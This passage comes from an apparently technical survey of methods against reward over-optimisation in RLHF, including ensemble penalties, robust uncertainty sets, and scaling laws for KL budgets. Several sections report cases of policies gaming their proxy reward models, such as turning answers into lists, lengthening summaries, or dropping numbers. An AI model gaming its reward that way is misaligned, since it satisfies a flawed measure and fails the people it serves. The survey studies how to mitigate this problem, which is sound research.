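Coste and colleagues tuned λ on the gold reward model and chose 0.5 for best-of-N because it performed best. They used 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning runs. They found that most reasonable values worked well and that λ might not need tuning. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later used 0.5 for a baseline ensemble of much larger models, citing the original paper's settings. That value had become a default, although its effect depends on the reward scale. Doubling all the scores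 quadruples the variance, so keeping the same balance would require halving λ.

The evidence on averaging is mixed. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports a summarisation test of a deliberately diverse ensemble. Optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to significant over-optimisation, which an uncertainty penalty eliminated.

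Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles in general. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but their scores diverged on the answers that optimisation produced, especially if their pretraining differed. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked best. With best-of-N on a summarisation task, the summaries they selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models.

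Even the best ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, up from about 8% in the preference data. Policies trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied more from the source, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All the reward models in each ensemble favoured these changes, so disagreement between them could not be used to detect the hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

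Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for the mean of an ensemble. As the ensemble gains independently trained members, the true return of a policy trained on that mean approaches that of a policy trained on the members' expected reward, and the gap shrinks as 1/√(number of members). The expected reward equals the true reward if the members' errors average zero, but if they share a bias, the ensemble converges on the biased reward as it grows.

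In the three-answer example, suppose three reward models score the false answer C at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The variance is only 0.0067, so a λ of 0.5 lowers C's score from 1.0 to 0.997. If all three models score B at 0.6, λ would have to exceed 60 for C to rank below B.

### Penalties on unsupported actions

Other methods penalise actions with little support in the data, without estimating an uncertainty for each one. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from logs, adjusts Q-values, the estimated returns from taking an action and then following the policy. Training lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours and raises those of logged actions, with a weight that sets the strength of the adjustment. In theory, the weight needed for a valid lower bound shrinks as the log grows, so it too covers sampling error. If the log records the proxy reward,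 the bound applies to the proxy return. In practice, as described earlier, experiments with the method built on settings already tuned to the test environments.

Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the β ln(*p*/*q*) of direct preference optimisation with β[ln(*p*/*q*) + *p*/*q*], where *p* and *q* are an answer's probabilities under the new policy and the reference policy. To rise from 0.1% to 50%, an answer must have a reward about 505β higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same, compared with 6.2β under direct preference optimisation. The β that the theory recommends falls as comparisons accumulate. It also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy, and designers have to assume that coverage.

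Inference-time pessimism, a related method for best-of-N, applies a chi-squared penalty when selecting an answer. It multiplies an answer's probability in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, whereas a KL penalty multiplies it by an exponential of the score. For the three-answer assistant, with the penalty written as β/2 times the divergence and β at 0.1, answer C gets a share of 31%, compared with 89% under a KL penalty with the same coefficient. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the method stops performance from falling as N grows but has difficulty beating ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Block also co-wrote the paper that introduced the method.

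A chi-squared penalty could cover misspecification if its weight were based on the reward model's total error, which includes both sampling error and misspecification. As the discussion of clipping showed, the root-mean-square error on known answers and the divergence together limit the average error on new ones. Measuring the total error requires some true-reward labels.

### Tying the penalty to the KL coefficient

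Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a variance penalty that needs no separate weight. They replace each answer's single score with a probability distribution over its possible rewards, called a posterior. An imaginary adversary may shift this distribution towards low rewards, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence. The worst case for the answer is then

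effective reward = −β ln E[e^(−*r*/β)],

where E is the average over the posterior. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β), the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2β). A very large β gives the mean of an ensemble, and a β approaching zero gives the minimum.

Hahami and colleagues write that the policy's KL coefficient and the adversary's penalty coefficient "need not coincide", but they set them equal for simplicity. The table applies the formula to the three-answer assistant, assuming that the scores for A and B are certain. The reference policy has a true return of 0.43.

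| β | σ for answer C | Effective reward of C | Share of C | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 39% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 3% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 83% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Under 0.01% | 0.55 |

The designer no longer chooses λ, but the outcome now depends on β and the posterior. Halving β loosens the limit on the policy and doubles the penalty on uncertainty, which helps if σ is 0.5 and hurts if σ is 0.1. At a β of 0.01, even a σ of 0.1 would push C below B, but it would also push down an equally uncertain answer that really was worth 1.0. And if the posterior comes from an ensemble whose members share an error, σ may be close to zero for the answers they all misjudge.

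The formula's λ also differs from values that worked in practice. At the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the formula gives a λ of 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 in their reinforcement learning run. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for a poorly calibrated posterior, and that calibration becomes essential when the formula sets λ. Calibration is difficult with small ensembles. With five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%, and the resulting penalty can put an answer below the lowest score any member gave it.

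The derivation is useful because it makes the assumptions behind each rule explicit. But β is usually a default or a tuned value, so the λ calculated from it depends on that choice.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Since ensembles can agree on a mistake, some researchers measure how unusual an answer is instead. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalise an answer's distance from the starting model's answers in the reward model's internal representation. They prove this is equivalent to a form of pessimism in that space. To tune the penalty, they propose tracking the share of answers that a statistical test flags as outliers, for example at the 1% level, which developers can calculate without the true reward. This share indicates reward hacking only if hacked answers are outliers in the representation, as they were across the four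 language models and 15 datasets they tested.

The "caution" method of Yu, Wu and Block applies a similar idea to best-of-N. It trains a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The predictor's errors should be small on familiar kinds of answer and larger on unfamiliar ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each answer's reward and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the predictor needs only prompts and generated answers, not human labels.

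Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on a harder mathematics set and a set of mixed reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test set | Reward model only | Caution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
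| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution greatly reduced the damage from a large N on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, and reduced it less on MATH-500. On the two unfamiliar sets, however, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with caution. The combination needed a heavier penalty on those sets, but developers can't tell from the method when a heavier penalty is needed.

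The weight on caution is therefore still a free choice. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues put the two scores on a common scale and blended them with different weights. Accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with 20% of the weight on caution, 80.2% with 60%, and 81.0% with 80%. They consider the method fairly robust to the weight, but say that less reliable reward models need more caution. Choosing the weight by these accuracy figures would mean tuning it on the true reward.

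Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately than smaller ones but gave worse final results (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%), because they also learned to reproduce unfamiliar answers. A developer therefore can't simply pick the predictor with the lowest error.

Caution measures unfamiliarity, which is only a proxy for reward error. In one example, it moved a wrong answer from first place among 1,000 candidates to 996th. The answer was long-winded and lacked the required format, so it looked unlike typical answers. A wrong answer in an ordinary style, such as one the language model gives 5% of the time, might receive almost no penalty.

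## Uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning and preference learning

Pessimism penalties lower the score of each uncertain answer, while robust optimisation protects against the worst case in a set of possible environments, rewards or datasets, called the uncertainty set. The radius of this set is the assumed bound on misspecification.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task with many steps. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. In the robust version, the planner knows only that these transition probabilities lie in some set. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, state the objective as

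max over policies of [min over transition probabilities in the set of the expected discounted return].

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst case for a single policy is NP-hard, so large problems are impractical to solve. Most methods therefore assume that the worst probabilities for each state and action can occur independently of the others, a condition called rectangularity. The planner can then work one step at a time, adding each action's reward to the discounted value of the next state under that action's worst probabilities. The assumption makes the result more cautious because it allows the worst probabilities for every state and action to occur together.

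For example, suppose a working delivery robot can drive fast and earn 1 per step, or drive carefully and earn 0.7. Careful driving never breaks it. Fast driving has broken it in 2% of past steps, but the actual rate could be higher by up to the radius of the uncertainty set. A broken robot earns nothing from then on. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, careful driving is worth 0.7/0.1 = 7, and fast driving with a breakdown rate of *p* is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9*p*).

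| Radius | Worst breakdown rate | Worst-case value of fast driving | Value of careful driving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8.47 | 7 | Fast |
| 0.02 | 4% | 7.35 | 7 | Fast |
| 0.05 | 7% | 6.13 | 7 | Careful |

The choice changes at a radius of about 0.028. If the true breakdown rate is 2%, a designer who sets the radius at 0.05 loses 1.47. If the true rate is 7%, a designer who sets the radius at 0.02 loses 0.87, and the robot earns 6.13, less than the supposed guarantee of 7.35.

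### Ways to size the set

If the designer picks the uncertainty set's radius from a grid by cross-validation, the worst-case guarantee holds only if the real environment lies in the set, and the trials don't show whether it does.

A confidence region uses the number of observations instead. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, measure distance from the observed frequencies by KL divergence and set

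radius = chi-squared quantile ÷ (2 × number of observations).

The quantile depends on the desired confidence and the number of possible next states. For the robot, which has two, it is 3.84 at 95% confidence. If the 2% estimate comes from 50 steps, the radius is 0.038 nats, the set includes breakdown rates up to 7.0%, and the robot should drive carefully. With 500 steps, the set stops at 3.3% and the robot should drive fast. (The formula is a large-sample approximation, so it is unreliable for the 50 steps, which include only one breakdown.)

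This method guarantees that the set contains the true probabilities for a single state-action pair about 95% of the time. A policy usually depends on many pairs. With 100 independent pairs, the chance that every set contains the true probabilities is below 1%, so a guarantee for the whole policy needs a much higher confidence level for each pair.

The same region contains every distribution that a statistical test would not reject at the 5% level. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus developed this idea into a general method, data-driven robust optimisation, in 2018. Different tests produce sets of different shapes, but each set contains the true distribution with the confidence level of its test. (Detection error probabilities use related reasoning to measure how often a test would confuse two models.)

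To build a Bayesian credible set, one starts with a prior belief about the transition probabilities, updates it with the observations, and keeps a region that holds, say, 95% of the resulting belief. In 2019, Russel and Petrik pointed out that the set only has to make the worst-case return no higher than the true return. It can therefore be smaller, because it doesn't have to contain the true probabilities. For the robot, only an underestimate of the breakdown rate matters, so an upper limit on that rate is enough.

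The guarantee depends on how good the prior is. After one breakdown in 50 steps, a prior that treats all breakdown rates as equally likely puts the 95% limit at 9.0%, so the robot should drive carefully. The limit falls to 3.1%, and the robot should drive fast, if the prior is instead centred on 1% and equivalent to about 100 earlier steps of data.

Blesch and Eisenhauer also ask which confidence level leads to the best decisions. In their example, a manager decides each month whether to replace a bus's engine. The data are 4,292 monthly mileage readings from 37 buses. Buses covered more than 10,000 miles in 1.2% of months. The worst case in the 95% confidence set raises this to 2.5%, or to 3.2% with half the data. If that 95% worst case were true, a manager who had relied on the observed frequencies would do about 14% worse than expected.

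To compare confidence levels, they simulated many possible mileage patterns, drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each, and computed the decisions that each level would produce. The best level depended on the criterion:

| Criterion | Best confidence level |
|---|---|
| Highest average return under the least favourable pattern | 36% |
| Smallest largest regret across patterns | 10% |
| Highest average return, with all patterns equally likely | 0% (no robustness) |

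All three levels are far below the conventional 95%. The chosen level is guaranteed to do best among those tested, on the chosen criterion, across the simulated patterns. It is not meant to ensure that the set contains the truth, and a 36% set misses the truth more often than not. The designer has to justify the criterion instead of the radius, and the resulting level applies only to this bus problem.

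### Uncertain rewards

Most of this work concerns uncertainty about how the environment behaves. Blesch and Eisenhauer leave out uncertain rewards because these bring their own computational difficulties, and Ho and colleagues take the rewards as given. Grand-Clément's lecture notes build their general model around uncertain transitions and cover uncertain rewards in a later chapter on related models.

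The methods for sizing an uncertainty set do not carry over easily to reward misspecification. Observing more trips improves the estimate of how often a robot breaks down, but collecting more proxy rewards does not show how far they are from the true reward.

The shape of the set also matters. Suppose the true reward could be lower than the proxy by up to *c* at each step, independently. In the worst case, every reward falls by *c*. This lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the policy with the best worst-case return is the one that maximises the proxy, whatever the value of *c*. The sets of correlated rewards described earlier avoid this problem because the possible loss grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

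### Uncertainty sets around preference data

Preference learning applies the same idea to datasets. The people who compared answers may differ from the model's users, or those users may ask different kinds of questions. A robust method therefore trains for the worst dataset within some distance of the one it has.

Suppose 90% of the prompts in a dataset are casual conversation and 10% are reasoning problems, but users' prompts will be split 70% to 30%. The total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move, is 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 0.44. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far each data point has to move, so it depends on how the designer measures the difference between two texts. A radius of 0.2 therefore allows a different amount of shift under each measure.

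*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* uses total variation. At each update, the algorithm gives more weight to the examples with the worst results, within the limit set by the radius. The experiments trained a 2-billion-parameter model at radii from 0.1 to 1.0. The table shows scores on tests that differ from the training data, with the best in each column in bold. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training a policy on the reward model, and DPO is direct preference optimisation.

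| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | PPO, RewardBench | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 48.7 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | **52.3** | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | **72.9** | 50.0 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 68.5 | **64.4** |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 49.6 | **70.6** | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 50.2 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Each column has a different best radius. A radius of 0.8 gives the best DPO score on one test but ruins the reward model. The reward model's gain at 0.2 is about the size of its standard error, and the PPO scores on RewardBench come from single runs. The paper selects the best radius using the same benchmarks that measure robustness, so the radii are tuned to those benchmarks.

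Reweighting also limits what the method can protect against. If labellers always preferred a fluent falsehood, no reweighting of the dataset can remove that preference. In the policy step, the worst case changes the mix of prompts but not the reward model's scores.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed KL and Wasserstein versions of robust direct preference optimization. The KL version weights each example in proportion to exp(loss ÷ τ), so the user sets a temperature, τ, and the radius of the uncertainty set follows from it. They used temperatures from 0.005 to 0.1. If one example's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, it gets 2.7 times the weight at a temperature of 0.1 and about 500 million times the weight at 0.005. At the lowest temperatures, training can therefore depend almost entirely on the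 few examples with the highest loss.

The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the data change slightly, with a weight of 0.005 or 0.01. The theorem behind this shortcut assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. That assumption suits sampling error, but not a lasting difference between labellers and users, which does not shrink with more data.

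With an 8-billion-parameter model and a temperature of 0.01, the KL version raised the score on an instruction-following test from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the score on a multi-step reasoning test from 0.44 to 0.36. Xu and colleagues call the radius "a design choice", and the main text gives no rule for selecting the values used in the experiments, so those values are best classed as assumed.

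In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trust the prompts and answers and guard only against errors in the preferences. They consider this uncertainty more important because people are inconsistent and subjective, and collecting more data does not change that. For each pair of answers, the method starts from an estimate, *q*, of the probability that people prefer the first one. A chi-squared ball of radius ρ around *q* contains every probability within √(ρ*q*(1 − *q*)) of it. With ρ at 0.25, the ball runs from 0.25 to 0.75 for an estimate of 0.5, and from 0.6 to 1 for an estimate of 0.8.

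Kim and colleagues suggest estimating *q* by averaging several annotators' votes. The number of votes could also determine the radius, ρ. The usual 95% confidence interval for *k* independent votes has the same form as the ball, with ρ = 3.84/*k*, so 20 votes would give a radius of 0.19. This would make ρ an estimate, although the interval is inaccurate for small *k*.

However, it would cover only the randomness of the votes. If all the annotators prefer the fluent falsehood, *q* is 1 and the ball contains only that value, whatever the radius. The same happens when each pair has a single label, and the method then reduces to ordinary direct preference optimisation. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a label of 1 with 1 − ε for extra protection, but the designer must choose ε too.

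### Label-flip rates

Some methods assume instead that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a version of direct preference optimisation for data in which each label has been reversed with probability ε. It replaces the loss on each pair with

[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label] ÷ (1 − 2ε).

On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on the correct labels. At a flip rate ε of 10%, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.125 and the opposite label gets −0.125. Xu and colleagues note that the method assumes ε is known. If the designer assumes 10% and the real rate is 20%, an eighth of the weight stays on the wrong labels.

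The flip rate might be estimated from how often annotators agree, assuming their errors are independent. If two annotators each make errors at a rate of ε, they agree on a share 1 − 2ε(1 − ε) of the pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which would imply a flip rate of about 16%.

This calculation treats every disagreement as an error. Under the logistic preference model described earlier, people also disagree because two answers are close in quality. With a reward gap of 1, 73% of people prefer the better answer, so two annotators agree only 61% of the time even if neither makes a mistake. The formula would give a flip rate of 27%, and correcting for it would remove real uncertainty.

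Agreement also misses the errors that annotators share. If they all prefer a fluent falsehood, they agree every time and the estimated flip rate is zero. Agreement therefore measures only the noise in the labels. Bounding their total error requires comparing them with more reliable labels, such as those of experts who check the facts.

### Minimising worst-case regret

Guarding against the worst return can make a method too cautious. Wang and colleagues minimise regret instead:

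min over policies of [max over rewards in the set of (best possible return − return of the chosen policy)].

Both returns in the bracket use the same reward, so a scenario that is equally bad for every policy no longer affects the choice. For each prompt, the set contains every reward whose total difference from the proxy, summed over all answers, is at most the radius. The worst case can therefore use the whole radius to raise the reward of one answer. This is the answer with the highest value of proxy score − radius × probability under the policy, so it scores well but the policy rarely gives it.

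The best policy hedges by giving some probability to the next-best answers. The table shows the exact solution for the three-answer assistant, whose reference policy has a true return of 0.43.

| Radius | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 7% | 27% | 67% | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.26 |
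| 5.0 | 28% | 32% | 40% | 0.30 |

The proxy overrates C by 1.0 and scores the other answers correctly, so a radius of 1.0 is exactly right. The policy's regret is 0.41, within the guaranteed limit of 0.48. But the policy does much worse than the reference policy, because the method doesn't use the fact that people trusted the reference. With a very large radius, the policy would give every answer equally often.

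Wang and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as the worst-case-return version if the proxy ranks all the answers correctly. That guarantee doesn't apply in this example because the proxy ranks the worst answer first. The worst-case-return version with a radius of 1.0 gives all three answers equally often and earns 0.33, compared with 0.19 for their method.

A language model has too many possible answers to compute the exact solution. In training, the method therefore samples a group of answers and adds a bonus to those with a high proxy score and a low probability within the group. The radius grows as the policy moves:

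radius = base value + α × KL divergence from the reference policy.

This rule comes from an inequality that bounds the average reward error by the sum of the KL divergence and a term for errors under the reference policy, divided by a constant. The reference-policy term is unknown, so the inequality explains why the radius should grow with KL divergence but can't be used to calculate the radius.

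Wang and colleagues describe how to estimate the base value by scoring a sample of the starting model's answers with both the proxy and a gold reward model and measuring the difference. To set the radius in their reported runs, they instead tried five values of α from 0.5 to 10, together with several temperatures for spreading the bonus, and chose an α of 10. For the versions with a fixed radius, they tried 10 and 20 and then settled on 40. Both choices were the largest values tested, so larger ones might have worked better. They recommend tuning α on validation prompts that the gold reward model scores.

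The main experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy that agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of answer pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with a growing radius | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO, no penalty | 1.20 | 27 |
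| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 36 |
| Worst-case return | 0.79 | 33 |

Regret clearly did better than worst-case return, and also better than unprotected training. But each peak was identified using the gold reward model, so a developer without one would not know when to stop training. The advantage also depends on the proxy, since the methods performed much more similarly with a larger reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs.

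None of these runs had a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that a KL limit does not correct a wrong reward, because the policy still maximises the same faulty proxy within a smaller space. They call the limit a "last-resort hedge" and prefer to change the reward itself.

Neither a KL limit, as they rightly point out, nor their own bonus contains information about which answers the proxy misjudges. The bonus depends only on the proxy scores and the policy's probabilities, so it doesn't reflect whether an answer deserves its score. In the three-answer example, a KL coefficient of 0.2 gave a true return of 0.29, higher than the regret method achieved with the correct radius. The results show only that their method hedged better than the alternatives in these experiments.

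### Fixing a target instead of a radius

In robust satisficing, the user sets a target for acceptable performance instead of a radius for the uncertainty set, and the method looks for the policy that can tolerate the most error while still reaching that target. Blesch and Eisenhauer cite a 2012 paper by Brown, De Giorgi and Sim for the related practice of choosing a level of robustness that secures a given worst-case performance.

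Suppose the delivery robot has to earn at least 7.5. Careful driving earns only 7, so the robot has to drive fast. Fast driving meets the target as long as the breakdown rate is no higher than 3.7%, which allows an error of 1.7 percentage points. If the target were 6.5, the method would choose careful driving, because it would meet the target whatever the breakdown rate of fast driving.

In a version that Long, Sim and Zhou published in 2023, the policy may miss the target, but the shortfall must stay in proportion to the error. The method finds the policy with the smallest *k* for which

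return ≥ target − *k* × distance from the estimated model

holds for every possible model. With a target of 7.5, *k* for fast driving is about 0.28 per percentage point of error in the breakdown rate. This version also describes what happens beyond the tolerated error, about which a fixed radius guarantees nothing.

A performance target is often easier to justify than a radius. A delivery company knows what earnings it needs, while few people have a view on the right radius in nats. Setting a target also yields the largest error the policy can tolerate, which the company can compare with evidence. The data support the plan after 500 steps, when the 95% set included errors up to 3.3%, below the 3.7% that the target allows, but not after 50 steps, when the set included errors up to 7.0%. Without such a comparison, the user knows how much error the policy can tolerate but not whether the actual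 error is smaller. Blesch and Eisenhauer also object that fixing a worst-case performance ignores the performance the policy gives up in all the other cases.

This advantage mostly disappears when the reward is misspecified. Suppose the designer of the three-answer assistant wants a true return of at least 0.5 and measures error by the largest gap between the proxy and the true reward on any answer. Always answering B is guaranteed to meet this target for errors up to 0.1, and always answering C for errors up to 0.5, so the method picks C, which has a true reward of zero. Changing the target would not help, because under this measure the policy with the highest proxy return tolerates the most error for any target.

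The designer would also have to express the target on the proxy's scale, and a reward model's score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any fixed level of what people want. "No worse than the reference policy" is a more natural target because people have already accepted that policy's behaviour, but checking whether a new policy meets it still requires some true-reward labels.

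## Setting the optimisation limit from measured over-optimisation

Developers who have some true-reward labels can find where over-optimisation begins and set the limit there. They optimise the proxy by increasing amounts, score the results with a gold reward model, human ratings or an answer checker, and see where the true reward peaks. The peak gives a KL budget, or a value of N for best-of-N sampling. Measuring the peak for every new model would be expensive, so much of this research looks for rules that predict where it will be.

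### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model, provided the labels instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, usually on 90,000 of these labelled comparisons, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

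The gold score rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in gold score closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-N: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the early rise and β the later decline (this β is not the KL coefficient). Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the proxy misjudging answers unlike those in its training data. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

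| Method | *d* at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | α/(2β) | α²/(4β²) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | e^(2α/β − 2) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |

Suppose best-of-N experiments gave an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.2. The gold score would peak at a *d* of 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per question. The gain there would be 0.8 standard deviations, and it would fall to zero by 16 nats.

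Errors in the coefficients matter more for reinforcement learning, because its peak depends on them exponentially. If the developer in this example underestimates β by a quarter, the limit rises from 4 to 7.1 nats and the policy loses 11% of the peak gain. In reinforcement learning with an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.4, the same underestimate raises the limit from 7.4 to 28 nats, and the policy loses 35% of the peak gain.

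Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so developers could predict the peak for a size they had not tried. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

The KL divergence at which the gold score peaks depends on the optimisation method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same change in gold score, so developers can't save compute by finding the peak with best-of-N and using it as the limit for reinforcement learning.

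In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and two similar methods. They used GPT-4's judgements of summaries as the gold score. A quadratic in *d*, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N, fitted about as well. Curves that fit the same points equally well can peak in different places, so a developer should measure near the peak instead of relying on a formula.

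Model size mattered more in these experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation with one of the three methods. These methods have no separate reward model, so changing the policy's size also changes the proxy. With loose KL budgets, the models did best after a quarter of their first pass through the data, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have missed the peak.

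### KL penalties and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

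If it held generally, developers could ignore the coefficient and stop at the right KL divergence. But the earlier results on resetting the reference policy suggest that how training reaches a given KL divergence also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also tested lowering the KL coefficient in steps, on a schedule whose ideal policy at each stage matched that of the resets. The schedule did better than a fixed coefficient but worse than resets. Longer stages between resets also gave a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. A KL limit measured with one training procedure may therefore be wrong for another.

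Fresh labels can also move the peak. Suppose developers divide training into *k* stages that each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and train a new proxy on new labels for each stage. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds β*d* ln *k* to the gold score. By that formula, two stages would double both the distance at which the gold score peaks and the gain at that peak. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, and it must fail when the stages become very short.

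### A KL budget that grows with the data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores but had no simple formula for the effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one, under which the KL budget should grow as ln(*pM*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the overlap between prompts.

In their model, every possible answer has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*. They prove that a policy with KL budget *K* can improve on the starting policy by at most

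σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

The part with *K* follows from a general inequality. For any quantity *f*, its average under the new policy is at most *K* plus the logarithm of the average of e^*f* under the old policy. The old policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its rewards follow the normal distribution. Taking *f* to be *t* times the reward above average gives

gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2,

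and the best choice of *t* turns the right-hand side into σ√(2*K*).

The part with *M* comes from counting answers. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and on average at most 2*pM* of these are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even a policy with access to the exact reward of every compared answer could only pick the best of the relevant ones. The highest of that many draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)) above the mean.

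If *p* is 0.01 and *M* is 300,000, the data support at most 8.7 nats and a gain of 4.17σ. Doubling the number of comparisons adds ln 2 (0.69) nats and raises the maximum gain by about 4%. Doubling the maximum gain would take more than 200 billion times as many comparisons.

### Testing the log-of-data rule

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. They then repeated the test with the ideal KL-penalised policy, which they approximated by reweighting the same answers.

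The peak gold score grew in line with √(ln *M*). This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels, and 95% to 96% when random noise altered about a third of the labels. Growth proportional to ln *M* fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the tests did not distinguish it from √(ln *M*). Fits proportional to √*M* or *M* were much worse.

These fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. They also omit *p*. The model assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison carries no information about similar answers. But the test prompts were all new, so the proxies did well only because they could generalise. Aouad and colleagues describe *p* as a stylised measure of that ability but give no way to measure it.

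The useful KL budget depends heavily on *p*. The paper also proves a guaranteed gain, which grows with the budget until the budget reaches ln(*p*√(2*M*)) nats. For 300,000 comparisons, the table shows the budgets at which the guaranteed gain and the maximum gain stop growing.

| Overlap, *p* | Guaranteed gain stops growing | Maximum gain stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 nats | 13.3 nats |
| 0.1 | 4.3 nats | 11.0 nats |
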